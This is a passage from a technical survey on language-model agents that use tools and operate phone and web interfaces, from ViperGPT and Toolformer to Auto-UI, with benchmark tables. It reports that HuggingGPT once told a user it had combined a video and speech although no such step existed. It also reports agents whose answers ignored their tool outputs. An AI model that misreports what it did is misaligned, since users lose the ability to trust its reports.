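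Surís and colleagues had no correct labels for the intermediate outputs, so instead of checking them, they disabled one function at a time, for example by making `find` return the whole image, and measured how far the RefCOCO score fell. The vision functions and the Python operations mattered about equally. This is good evidence that the programs use both, but it doesn't show how often the intermediate outputs are correct.

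A program can also be readable without explaining much. ViperGPT's prompt advises Codex to pass questions about relations, such as "What is in front of the horse?", directly to BLIP-2. The resulting program is a single call containing the whole question, so the reasoning happens inside BLIP-2, as it would in an end-to-end system.

### How much did the programs contribute?

Surís and colleagues chose which functions Codex could use for each benchmark. The OK-VQA version, for example, used only BLIP-2 and GPT-3. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) gave Codex the full set of image functions every time. ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 fell from 6.2 points to 2.1 on GQA, and on OK-VQA it went from 11.1 points ahead to 3.6 points behind. The comparison isn't exact, because the original task-specific prompts were not public and Khandelwal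 and colleagues could not reproduce them.

Khandelwal and colleagues then removed every function except the one that calls BLIP-2. This version kept 95% of the full system's performance on questions with free-form answers and did better than the full system on two multiple-choice tests. Removing only BLIP-2 left 84% of the performance on free-form questions, which they take as a sign of robustness. But that figure depends on having a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the correct one. Under OK-VQA's own scoring, which compares the wording, removing BLIP-2 cut the score from 37.2% to 7.7%.

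Another experiment replaced the program with a conversation in which a language model asked BLIP-2 one question at a time in plain English and read each reply before choosing the next question, much as in a ReAct loop. On three of the four free-form benchmarks, this method reached 92% of the performance of a ViperGPT version that could call only BLIP-2. It scored higher than that version on the two multiple-choice tests, with 63.0% against 58.9% and 64.6% against 47.7%. The programs scored higher on VQAv2, which includes counting questions, with 64.4% against 57.8%. The language model could therefore break a question into parts without code, though code seems to have helped on some kinds of question.

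Codex also made more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. Its programs crashed in 1% to 2% of cases on the benchmarks closest to those ViperGPT was designed for, and in 12% and 18% on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. *PropTest* (2024) tries to catch faulty programs by generating tests for properties a correct answer should have, such as its data type. A data-type test could reject a program that returned a picture when the user had asked for a number, but it would accept one that returned the wrong number.

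### Hand-made examples and an attempt to replace them

ViperGPT needed no training, but people had to write worked examples for each dataset. Stanic and colleagues ran the published code on RefCOCO and scored 60.5 instead of the reported 72.0. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI had discontinued Codex, and the change of model may explain part of the difference. When they removed the 16 hand-written examples, the score fell to 46.7. The examples contained advice about the dataset, for instance that a query about clothing should return the person wearing it.

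The published code also had fallbacks that the paper's equations leave out. If a program failed to return a box, the system returned an average box, and if a GQA program crashed, it passed the question to BLIP-2. These fallbacks raise scores, but they make it harder to tell how much the programs contribute to them.

Stanic and colleagues proposed several repairs. They noticed that language models often confused directions. When asked for the second person from the right, a model would correctly sort the people from left to right but then take the second in the list instead of the second from last. The researchers therefore designed an API with functions for spatial and temporal operations, such as sorting crops from left to right or returning the part of a video after an event. They call the API abstract because the model no longer has to write the low-level steps.

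The system also writes its own worked examples. It attempts 16 questions with known answers, without any examples in its prompt, and uses the programs that score best as examples for new questions. People still have to supply the 16 answers, but they don't have to write any code.

The remaining repairs deal with crashes. The system can generate a new program, and if the object detector found nothing, it can lower the detector's threshold and try again. Generating the new program from scratch helped, but showing the model its failed program and the error message did not. The table shows the effect of adding each repair in turn.

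| Version | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | GQA | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT's API, no examples | 38.4 | 32.0 | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| With the abstract API | 42.3 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| With automatic examples | 47.3 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| With new attempts after crashes | 48.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| With an adjustable detector | 51.2 | 45.7 | 33.4 | – |
| No generated program | 33.5 | 31.7 | 40.1 | 58.9 |

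Every repair helped, and the abstract API made a large difference on videos. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ViperGPT's, because Stanic and colleagues used different vision and language models. The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same detector and question-answering model without generated programs. Programs were far better at locating objects, but on GQA the question-answering model did better when given the whole question. On NExT-QA, captioning one frame per second and giving the captions to a language model worked nearly as well as the programs.

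### Models that write code to inspect images

Vision-language models continued to improve, and by 2025 researchers were training single models to both interpret images and write code. Such a model looks at the image, writes code to crop or enlarge part of it, looks at the result and continues reasoning, which researchers call "thinking with images". This follows the ReAct loop, whereas ViperGPT wrote its whole program before running any of it.

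*MindWatcher* (2025) has tools for cropping and zooming, as well as a Python interpreter. In *S1-VL* (2026), the model can write arbitrary Python, for instance to raise the contrast or draw guide lines, and variables persist from one step to the next. The tools in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) include a Python session with the images already loaded and a zoom function that takes the corners of a box. A ViperGPT program could pass the word "muffin" to GLIP, which would find the box. To use this zoom function, the model has to supply the coordinates, so it does the grounding itself.

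The model also writes the final answer itself, which removes the guarantee that ViperGPT had. In one case from *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had to identify the material of a glove wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the original picture, and then answered.

Guo and colleagues studied two agents that write such code, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. They compared each agent with a copy told not to use tools and with a separate model trained to reason only in text. For 96.0% of the problems that Thyme solved with tools, at least one of these alternatives also succeeded. For DeepEyesV2, the figure was 93.2%. Counting a success by either alternative raises these percentages, but the tool-free copies alone also scored close to the originals on most benchmarks.

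To find out whether models use what they see after zooming, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop that a model requested with a crop from elsewhere in the same image. They tested six models. These are the results for four of them on V*, a test of small details in large photos:

| Model | Accuracy with real crops | Accuracy with wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
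| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with the wrong crops, so their answers on this test hardly depended on zooming. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did depend on it. They often wrote in their reasoning that the crops were wrong, and they kept requesting new ones, frequently until they reached the limit on calls. These unfinished runs caused part of their drop in accuracy, but accuracy stayed well below normal even when Wang and colleagues forced a final answer.

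Training can work even without the returned images. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), models that received a short note in place of each processed image did at least as well as models that received the image. However, the models that received images had stopped using tools by step 300 of training, so the result may reflect a problem with that training run more than the value of images in general. *FaithEyes* (2026) tries to make the images contribute to the answer by adding a second model, which judges whether each processed image helps and reports back to the first. *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) returns to ViperGPT's division of labor for agents that write code from a visual design. Its coding agent calls separate visual tools to inspect images instead of relying on its own vision.

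Code helps more clearly when the answer requires a calculation over the pixels. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 30 kinds of task that nobody can solve by looking, such as finding exactly how many pixels a photo has been shifted. The model gets a Python interpreter but no ready-made vision functions, so it has to write the method itself, and the program's output is the answer. GPT-5.6-luna solved 25.0% of the tasks without tools and 43.0% with the interpreter.

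Many of the remaining failures were silent, as in the muffin example, but the faults were now in the code. A position could be off by one, or a subtraction could wrap around to a large positive number because the image format doesn't allow negative values. Yang and colleagues had the model rerun its failed programs on practice tasks with known answers, examine the intermediate results and write short instructions for avoiding the same faults. With these instructions in its prompt, GPT-5.6-luna solved 66.6% of new tasks of the same kinds.

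## 2023: Models that choose from a catalogue of tools

ViperGPT's programs called functions from a short list, mostly for vision, that the researchers had chosen. Between February and April 2023, other groups gave language models wider catalogues that included search engines, calculators, image generators and speech models, and left more of the choice to the model. The designs differ in how the model learns to choose a tool and in whether it chooses before or after it has any results.

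### Toolformer: training on calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert tool calls into the text it writes. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering model. People wrote a handful of example calls for each tool, and GPT-J produced the rest of the training data.

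GPT-J first proposed tool calls at points in ordinary web text where they might help. In a sentence giving the length of the Nile, for instance, it proposed placing a call for that length just before the number. A program then ran the calls, and a filter discarded those that didn't make the following words easier to predict.

The filter compares losses. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position i, Lᵢ⁺ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. Lᵢ⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one without any call and one with the call but no result. The call stays in the training data only if

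Lᵢ⁻ − Lᵢ⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Lᵢ⁻ includes the call without its result because a question can give away part of its answer, and the filter should credit only what the tool adds. The loss covers just the next five tokens, with the most weight on the first, so a call has to come right before the information it supplies.

The call about the Nile lowered the loss by 2.08. Another call divided 85 by 23 in a sentence where 85 was a number of patients and 23 a percentage, and it raised the loss by 0.02. The filter can make mistakes, though. A headline about a "fast train to success" prompted a Wikipedia search that returned a useless article about a song, but the call still lowered the loss by 0.92.

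Schick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls. When the trained model writes a call, the harness pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | Solve math word problems | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
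| MAWPS | Solve math word problems | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| T-REx | Complete a factual statement | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, on the first three benchmarks, and the scores with calls disabled show that most of the gain came from the tools. On TriviaQA, Schick and colleagues switched off the question-answering tool, so Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search and did much worse than GPT-3. They blame the simple search engine and the model's inability to try a different query.

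Toolformer could make only one call per input, a limit that kept it from calling tools endlessly. It also had no training examples in which one tool's output became another's input, because GPT-J had proposed each call independently. Toolformer therefore could not find a footballer's current team by checking the date and then asking about that year.

### Visual ChatGPT and MM-REACT: vision tools in a conversation

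Two Microsoft teams built systems that chained tools without training. The ChatGPT models they used accepted only text, so both systems represented an image by its file name. The language model passed the name to a vision model and got back text or the name of a new file.

*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin et al., 2023) connects ChatGPT to 22 vision tools for describing, generating and editing images. The prompt gives each tool's name, purpose, input and output formats and sometimes an example. After every user message, the harness adds the thought "Do I need to use a tool?" for the model to continue. The model then follows a ReAct loop until it can answer.

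In one example, the user uploads a picture of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower based on the picture's depth, in the style of a cartoon. The model calls a depth estimator, then an image generator that follows the depth map, then a tool that changes the style. Each new file name records the operation and the source image, which helps the model keep track of the versions.

*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop mainly to interpret images, for example to add up travel costs from several receipts. To call a tool, the model wrote a request that began with "Assistant," and the harness searched for this word to tell requests from answers. An object detector returned a list of names and box coordinates, and the language model could sometimes use the coordinates to work out which object was on the left.

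Neither paper reports how often its system succeeds. Wu and colleagues show selected conversations, including some in which the system failed after they removed part of the prompt. The removed instructions plausibly mattered, but one conversation per instruction is too little to measure how much. Yang, Li and colleagues write that accuracy was hard to measure because no suitable labeled benchmarks existed.

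### HuggingGPT: reading an invoice aloud

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger catalogue, the models that developers publish on the website Hugging Face. A language model such as GPT-3.5 plans the work and selects the models, and the harness runs them. In one of the paper's examples, the user gives the system a picture of an invoice number and asks it to read the number out.

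**Task planning.** The language model receives the request, a list of supported task types and some worked examples. It writes the whole task list before any other model runs:

| Id | Task | Depends on | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `image-to-text` | −1 (nothing) | `example.jpg` |
| 1 | `text-to-speech` | 0 | `<resource>-0` |

The input of task 1 is a placeholder for the output of task 0, which doesn't exist yet.

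**Model selection.** For each task, the harness finds models of the right type, ranks them by downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt. The language model chooses TrOCR, which reads printed text, for the first task and FastSpeech 2, which generates speech, for the second.

During task execution, TrOCR returns "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". The harness substitutes this text for the placeholder and passes it to FastSpeech 2, which produces an audio file.

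**Response generation.** The language model receives the request, the task list, the selected models and their results, and writes a reply containing the invoice number and the location of the audio file.

The reply can be wrong even when every task has run. Another user asked for a video of an astronaut walking in space, with dubbing. The plan had one task to generate the video and another to generate the speech. The system replied that it had combined them, but the plan had no task for doing so, and the listed results were two separate files.

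Shen and colleagues mostly tested planning. They collected 3,497 requests, had GPT-4 write the reference plans, and checked whether other models chose the same types of task. They ignored the inputs, so a plan that ran the right tool on the wrong picture could count as correct. The reference plans were also doubtful, because when GPT-4 was the planner, its best accuracy on requests with a single task was 67.5%. On 46 harder requests with plans written by people, GPT-4 got 41.4% of the sequential plans and 58.3% of the branching plans right.

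Three people also judged complete runs on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 in control, 91.2% of the plans could run, but only 63.1% of the requests ended in a satisfactory result. The paper does not compare HuggingGPT with a step-by-step agent or with a single model that handles images directly, and reports no figures for time or cost.

### Chameleon: a sequence of modules

*Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) also has a language model plan everything first, but the plan is just a list of module names. The 13 modules include an image captioner, a text detector, Bing search, a Python program generator and a module that writes a worked solution. To identify the persuasive technique in an advertisement, the planner lists the text detector, knowledge retrieval, the solution generator and the answer generator, in that order.

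Each module Mᵗ receives the current version of the question, xᵗ⁻¹, and a cache of everything the earlier modules found, cᵗ⁻¹:

yᵗ = Mᵗ(xᵗ⁻¹; cᵗ⁻¹)

The output yᵗ then updates the question, the cache or both. A table lookup module, for instance, can shorten a table in the question to the relevant rows. If the planner writes an invalid sequence, the harness runs a standard one instead.

Lu and colleagues tested Chameleon on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many with pictures, and on TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables. With GPT-4, Chameleon scored 86.54% on ScienceQA and 98.78% on TabMWP. They compare the ScienceQA score with the best earlier result from a prompted model, 75.17% for GPT-3 with chain-of-thought prompting. But GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting scored 83.99%, so the tools contributed 2.55 points of the 11.37-point improvement and the newer model contributed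 the rest. On TabMWP, GPT-4 scored 96.93% by writing and running a Python program, less than two points below Chameleon.

Chameleon improved GPT-4's score on ScienceQA questions with images by more than its average gain, from 71.49% to 77.64%. On questions without any picture or accompanying text, the score fell slightly, from 92.89% to 92.13%.

The choice of tools also depended on which model did the planning. ChatGPT used Bing for 3% of the science questions and GPT-4 for 11%. GPT-4 inferred from the tool descriptions that the module that writes search queries should come before the search, and it consistently put them in that order, which ChatGPT did not do reliably.

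### Planning everything first or deciding after each result

HuggingGPT and Chameleon choose all their tools before running any of them. Visual ChatGPT and MM-REACT choose one tool at a time, after reading the previous result. The two approaches differ in cost, recovery from errors and the ability to run tools in parallel.

Planning first can reduce the number of calls to the language model. For a task with n tool steps, a step-by-step agent typically needs n + 1 calls, one to choose each step and one to write the answer. A planner with fixed tools needs two, one for the plan and one for the answer. HuggingGPT loses this advantage because it also makes a call to select a model for each step. The invoice request takes four calls, whereas a step-by-step agent with the same two tools would need three. But the step-by-step agent has to process a history that grows with every result.

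A step-by-step agent can recover from more kinds of error than HuggingGPT can. If the invoice were in French, it could read the extracted text and add a translation step before generating the speech. HuggingGPT's plan has no translation step, so the speech model would receive the French text. But text in the picture can't add steps to HuggingGPT's plan, just as it can't add steps to ViperGPT's programs.

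However, a step-by-step agent recovers only if it notices the error. Shen and colleagues warn that one wrong prediction can send the process into an endless loop, while a complete plan at least ends. They suggest combining the two approaches and don't claim that either is better.

A full plan makes it easier to run tasks in parallel, provided that it records which tasks depend on others. HuggingGPT could generate the astronaut video and the speech at the same time because neither task needed the other's output. Chameleon's plan is a sequence, so its modules run one after another even when two are independent. An agent that requests one tool and waits for the result has the same limitation. Later commercial interfaces let the model request several independent calls in one turn, then decide what to do next when the results arrive.

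### AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards released the open-source program AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. It quickly became popular on GitHub and social media and made the step-by-step approach famous. The user gave it a goal, and a model such as GPT-4 repeatedly wrote its thoughts, a plan and a criticism of that plan, then issued a command to search the web, edit a file or run code. It could continue without further instructions, but it often failed to finish. *On AutoGPT*, a forum post from the time, described it as prone to distraction, confusion and loops, though some users found it helpful for market research. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested it on two of the benchmarks that ReAct had used. With GPT-4, it succeeded at 24% of 50 WebShop requests and 48.5% of 134 ALFWorld games. In 32% of the shopping runs, which had a limit of 20 steps, it bought nothing. With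 GPT-3.5, the success rates were 12% and 7.5%.

Newer agents still get stuck in loops. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on long tasks are especially vulnerable to mistakes in the first steps. The agents rarely detect these mistakes, and often repeat themselves or reach a step limit instead of reconsidering the faulty step.

### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

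The systems of early 2023 depended on the language model writing its requests in exactly the right format. When Yang, Yue and He ran AutoGPT with Vicuna, an open model, it scored zero on both benchmarks. They attribute the WebShop failure to Vicuna's inability to format commands correctly.

In June 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 trained to make tool calls, a feature it named function calling. A developer sends the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model replies with either ordinary text or a structured request that names a function and supplies the inputs, and the harness runs that function. Other companies added the same ability to their models.

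This combines two of the earlier designs. As with Toolformer, the model learns during training when and how to call a tool. But the tool descriptions are in the prompt, as in Visual ChatGPT, so a developer can add a tool without retraining the model.

Developers still had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each service. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. The owner of a calendar or database can set up an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and runs them on request. Any compatible application can then pass the list to its model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the standard.

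A standard makes it easy to connect many tools, but their descriptions take up space in the prompt, a problem the 2023 systems already had. MM-REACT had to fit its instructions, examples and conversation into 4,096 tokens, and Wu and colleagues expected that a catalogue of thousands of models would need a filter. HuggingGPT filtered models by task type and downloads, which could exclude a less downloaded model that suited the request better.

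Current models accept much longer prompts, but Badhe and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that long procedural instructions in the prompt slow a model down and reduce its accuracy. That finding concerns instructions in general, so it doesn't measure how often a model picks the wrong tool from a long list.

One response is to package instructions and tools as skills. The agent reads a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions only if the skill fits the task. A web search skill, for example, can include the search tool and a procedure for failures, such as trying an archived copy when a page doesn't load. The agent then has a tested recovery step and doesn't have to invent one after the error.

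## 2023: Controlling apps through text descriptions of the screen

The tool-using systems of early 2023 called prewritten functions, but most phone apps offer few such functions to outside programs. The language models available to researchers also mostly accepted only text. To let these models operate apps, researchers converted each screen into a short text description with numbered elements and had the model answer with an element's number.

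### Turning a screen into numbered elements

Wang, Li and Li (2022), in *Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models*, developed a text format for describing Android screens to a language model. They started from the view hierarchy, Android's internal tree of the elements on the screen. The full tree was too long for their model, PaLM, which accepted 1,920 tokens, so their program kept only the visible elements at the ends of the branches. It rewrote each one as a line of HTML, using `<input>` for a text box and `<img>` for a picture. They chose HTML because PaLM's training data contained a lot of it.

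Some apps don't expose a usable tree. In that case, a program can run character recognition and an icon detector on the screenshot and write the results in the same format. A made-up screen from a notes app might look like this:

```
<img id=0 alt="Back icon"></img>
<p id=1>Shopping list</p>
<p id=2>Eggs</p>
<input id=3>Add an item</input>
<img id=4 alt="Delete icon"></img>
```

If the goal is "add milk to my shopping list", the model should reply `{"action_type": "click", "idx": 3}`. The harness taps that element, and at the next step the model replies `{"action_type": "type", "text": "milk"}`. The model grounds each tap by choosing from a list of elements instead of giving coordinates, so it can't tap anything missing from the list.

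Wang and colleagues tried the format on PixelHelp, a set of 187 multi-step instructions for Google phones. With two worked examples from other apps in its prompt, PaLM picked the right element 75% of the time and got 34% of the instructions entirely right. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples reached 89% and 71%. In a separate test, the answers to 57 of 288 questions about screen contents were visible in the screenshot but absent from the view hierarchy.

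### RCI: a model that criticizes its own plan

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, applied the text-only approach to MiniWoB++, the suite of miniature web tasks. In their method, RCI ("Recursively Criticizes and Improves"), the model first writes a plan. It then looks for problems with the plan in response to a second prompt, and writes a better version in response to a third.

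The agent then chooses each action in three stages. It proposes the next action from the plan, revises the proposal to fit the current page's HTML, and then rewrites it, up to three times, until it matches a permitted command format.

The second stage can repair a bad plan or spoil a good one. In one run, the task was to click an "ok" button, but the plan began by typing meaningless text. After considering the page, the model clicked the button instead. When the task was to press the button labeled "x" in a dialog box, the model first chose the right button, then switched to "OK". Kim and colleagues removed the stage for that task.

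Kim and colleagues report results on 55 tasks, with two or three demonstrations in the prompt for most of them. The success rates they list average about 91% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 94% when GPT-4 handles some of the tasks. A language model fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations scored far lower. Only the 2022 system trained on 2.4 million demonstrations scored higher. For some tasks, that system chose the text to type from a prepared list, and without the list it scored lower than Kim and colleagues' agent.

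These averages leave out some common MiniWoB++ tasks whose HTML was too long for the model. The agent did badly where the HTML described the screen poorly. It solved 40% of the tasks that required counting shapes in a picture. In a number-guessing game, it planned to try every digit in order but lost its place in a sequence of more than 50 steps, and it succeeded 20% of the time.

Self-criticism itself may not explain the improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, RCI raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 78% to 85%, but the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. Without this signal, accuracy fell to 73%, because the model changed answers that were already right. On the web tasks, removing any of the three stages lowered the success rate. Removing the format check cut the rate by 60% even on the easier tasks, so much of the benefit came from making the commands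 executable.

### Mind2Web: filtering a page before reading it

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites, such as booking a trip or finding a product. Crowd workers proposed the tasks and demonstrated them in a browser while a program saved every page. These real pages had 1,135 elements on average, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++, and the tasks took an average of 7.3 actions.

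The MindAct agent uses two models. A small one with 86 million parameters scores every element on the page against the task and the previous actions, and keeps the best 50. A larger model then receives these in groups of five and, for each group, picks one element or answers "none of the above". The chosen elements are regrouped and the process repeats until one remains or the model has rejected them all. The larger model also outputs the operation, such as a click or text to type.

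The multiple-choice format made a large difference. One version of Flan-T5, an open Google model, got 17.5% of the steps right when it had to write out the target element, and 41.0% when it chose from options. These are the results for the largest version, which Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,000 of the tasks, and for GPT-4 with three examples in its prompt:

| Test | Steps correct, Flan-T5 | Whole tasks correct, Flan-T5 | Steps correct, GPT-4 |
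|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 52.0% | 5.2% | 36.2% |
| New websites | 38.9% | 5.1% | 30.1% |
| New kinds of website | 39.6% | 2.9% | 26.4% |

GPT-4 was tested on only 50 tasks per test, with 10 candidate elements instead of 50. Flan-T5 did about as well on new kinds of website as on new websites of a familiar kind. Deng and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty more to varied page designs than to unfamiliar subjects.

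The filter dropped the correct element in 11% to 15% of cases, and the larger model could not recover it. The scoring is too strict in places. According to *ScribeAgent* (2024), it marks an agent wrong for clicking a text box before typing in it, or for choosing an element nested inside the expected one, even if clicking either has the same effect.

### AutoDroid: exploring the app in advance

Even a perfect description of the current screen doesn't show the model where each button leads. In one calendar app, the command to delete all events is in the settings, which are reached through "More options". Neither label is obviously related to deleting events.

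*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a program explore each app before the agent receives any tasks. The program presses buttons at random for half an hour to an hour and records which screen each press leads to. A language model then describes what each element does, and the system stores the description with the route to the element. When a user asks to remove all events, for example, the system finds the stored descriptions closest in meaning to the request and adds hints to the screen text. The line for "More options" then includes a note that this button leads to a screen where the user can delete all events.

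AutoDroid also shortens the text by merging elements that do the same thing and dropping those without any content. Wen and colleagues estimated that a raw Android screen takes about 40,000 tokens. Their prompts averaged 339 tokens, compared with 625 in Wang and colleagues' format. The harness scrolls through each screen beforehand and includes what it finds, because language models rarely scrolled on their own.

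The test set, DroidTask, has 158 tasks in 13 open-source apps. With GPT-4, AutoDroid chose 90.9% of actions correctly, compared with 54.5% for the older format. Some of that gap exists because the older system never recognized that a task was finished. On clicks alone, AutoDroid scored 91.2% and the older system 65.4%.

AutoDroid's 71.3% "completion rate" is the share of tasks in which every action the agent predicted on recorded screens matched the annotator's. The agent could therefore fail a task by entering a phone number before a name if the annotator had done the reverse, but it never had to deal with the consequences of a wrong tap.

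The system masks names, phone numbers and email addresses before sending a prompt to an online model, and asks the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting data. In five apps where such actions were likely, it flagged 80.5% of the actions that annotators considered risky, and a quarter of its warnings were false alarms.

### Android in the Wild

DroidTask and PixelHelp were too small to train a model on. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) released *Android in the Wild*, a dataset of 715,142 recorded episodes, each with an instruction and the screenshots and actions that followed. The largest earlier dataset of this kind had about 4,700 episodes. The new one covers 30,378 different instructions, more than 350 apps and websites, and four versions of Android.

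| Subset | Content | Episodes | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | Tasks in Gmail, Photos, Settings and similar apps | 625,542 | 306 |
| Install | Installing apps and logging in | 25,760 | 688 |
| WebShopping | Searching for products and filling carts | 28,061 | 13,473 |
| General | Questions and miscellaneous tasks | 9,476 | 545 |
| Single | Single-step tasks, mostly from shopping | 26,303 | 15,366 |

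The headline figure overstates the variety, because 87% of the episodes come from GoogleApps, which has only 306 instructions. Paid contractors recorded the episodes on simulated phones, using a mouse and keyboard. Each episode began on a random screen, so they had to find the right app. For the Single subset, they watched existing recordings, picked out short passages and described what each achieved, for example "add item to cart".

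An action has up to four fields: its type, a touch point, a lift point and any typed text. The main type is the dual-point gesture, which records where the finger lands and where it leaves the screen. The gesture is a tap if the two points are at most 0.04 of the screen apart, and a scroll or drag otherwise. Dual-point gestures can therefore operate sliders and sideways menus, which a list of clickable elements can't easily represent. The other types are typing, pressing back, home or enter, and ending the episode as "task complete" or "task impossible".

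**The matching rule.** To score a model, a program compares each predicted action with the recorded one. The types must be the same. For two taps at positions p and p*, it then requires

‖p − p*‖ ≤ 0.14, or p and p* in the same detected box

The distance is again measured as a fraction of the screen. The program first enlarges each detected box to 240% of its size. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal. The partial score is the share of correct actions in an episode. An episode gets the complete score only if every action matches.

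This is generous for single actions. It would accept the misplaced tap from the dark-mode example, and it counts a scroll up as a match for a scroll down. Yet the rule also rejects good alternatives, such as pressing the phone's back button instead of the app's own. (A later section takes up how such scores relate to finished tasks.)

### PaLM 2 against a model trained on the recordings

Rawles and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. PaLM 2, a general language model, received the screen as HTML-like text and replied with an element number. The other agent learned by behavioral cloning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded human actions. It too worked from the recognized text and icons, but it could output a gesture anywhere on the screen. The table shows the average partial scores, in percent:

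| Agent | Standard test | New Android version | New apps and websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, no examples | 30.9 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| PaLM 2, five examples, reasoning and history | 39.6 | 29.5 | 35.8 |
| Behavioral cloning, current screen only | 68.7 | 59.2 | 52.2 |
| Behavioral cloning with history | 73.1 | 63.2 | 59.7 |

The small trained model scored highest in every comparison, though its score fell 13 points on unfamiliar apps and websites. PaLM 2's scores are less certain because Rawles and colleagues ran it on only 288 episodes per test, which puts its 39.6% score somewhere between 34% and 46%.

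The format explains part of the gap. In 33% of the standard test episodes, the contractor had tapped somewhere that matched no detected element, so PaLM 2 had no element number to answer with. It scored 58% on the actions it could express. That was still well below the other agent's score, but PaLM 2 had five examples to learn from, while the other agent had most of the dataset.

### Two costs, and a test from 2026

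Zhang and Zhang (2023) argue in *You Only Look at Screens* that converting screens to text makes the inputs long and lets parsing mistakes carry over into the agent's decisions. Their agent, Auto-GUI (also known as Auto-UI), predicts actions from the screenshot alone.

The samples that Rawles and colleagues gave PaLM 2 contained parsing mistakes. One screen asked the user to download the latest version of Gmail to attach files from Drive, but character recognition broke this sentence into about ten elements and put some of them in the wrong order.

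Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, measured how much a screenshot helps. Their benchmark, DailyDroid, has 75 everyday tasks in 25 apps, including YouTube, Instagram and Google Maps. They ran each task once with the screen text alone and once with a screenshot added, using two OpenAI models:

| Model | Input | Tasks completed | Average cost of a successful run |
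|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 20 (26.7%) | $0.09 |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshot | 24 (32.0%) | $2.46 |
| o4-mini | Text | 22 (29.3%) | $0.008 |
| o4-mini | Text and screenshot | 25 (33.3%) | $0.19 |

With the screenshot, one model completed four more tasks and the other three more, but each task was run only once, so the gains could be due to chance. The screenshot did supply information that the text lacked. In one task the agent had to end a phone call, and only the version with the screenshot found the red hang-up button.

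About a third of all runs failed because of parsing mistakes, where the harness could not retrieve the app's interface as text. Adding a screenshot hardly changed this number, because the agent still had to act on elements from the text. Sometimes the model correctly identified the next step from the screenshot, but the button it needed was missing from the text.

The results don't support the complaint about long inputs, since text was about 25 times cheaper. But that ratio probably reflects this harness more than it reflects images. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, the $2.46 spent on a run of about six steps would buy almost a million input tokens. They also recommend text for privacy, because a screenshot can expose messages and other personal details that the task doesn't require.

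Both models were old by 2026, and the harness stopped every run after 10 steps, so the low success rates don't represent current agents. The study also didn't include an agent that worked from screenshots alone. Such an agent could have tapped the missing buttons directly if it could locate them.

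## September 2023: Auto-UI predicts actions from the screenshot alone

Zhang and Zhang trained Auto-UI to output screen positions directly, so it can tap buttons that a text description leaves out. They renamed the system Auto-GUI for the 2024 conference version, but later papers mostly kept the original name.

Auto-UI takes a screenshot instead of a text description of the screen, but it still receives the user's goal and its past actions as text. Because Auto-UI outputs screen positions, the harness needs neither a list of elements nor access to the app's internal functions.

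### Combining the image and the text

Auto-UI processes the screenshot with the image encoder from BLIP-2, the model that ViperGPT used for simple questions about pictures. The encoder is frozen, so training doesn't change its parameters. The text half follows the design of T5, a Google language model in which an encoder turns the input into vectors and a decoder writes the output. Zhang and Zhang started from FLAN-Alpaca, a T5 model already trained to follow instructions, in sizes of about 60, 200 and 700 million parameters.

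At each step, Auto-UI computes

H_screen = VisionExtractor(X_screen)

H′_screen = W H_screen

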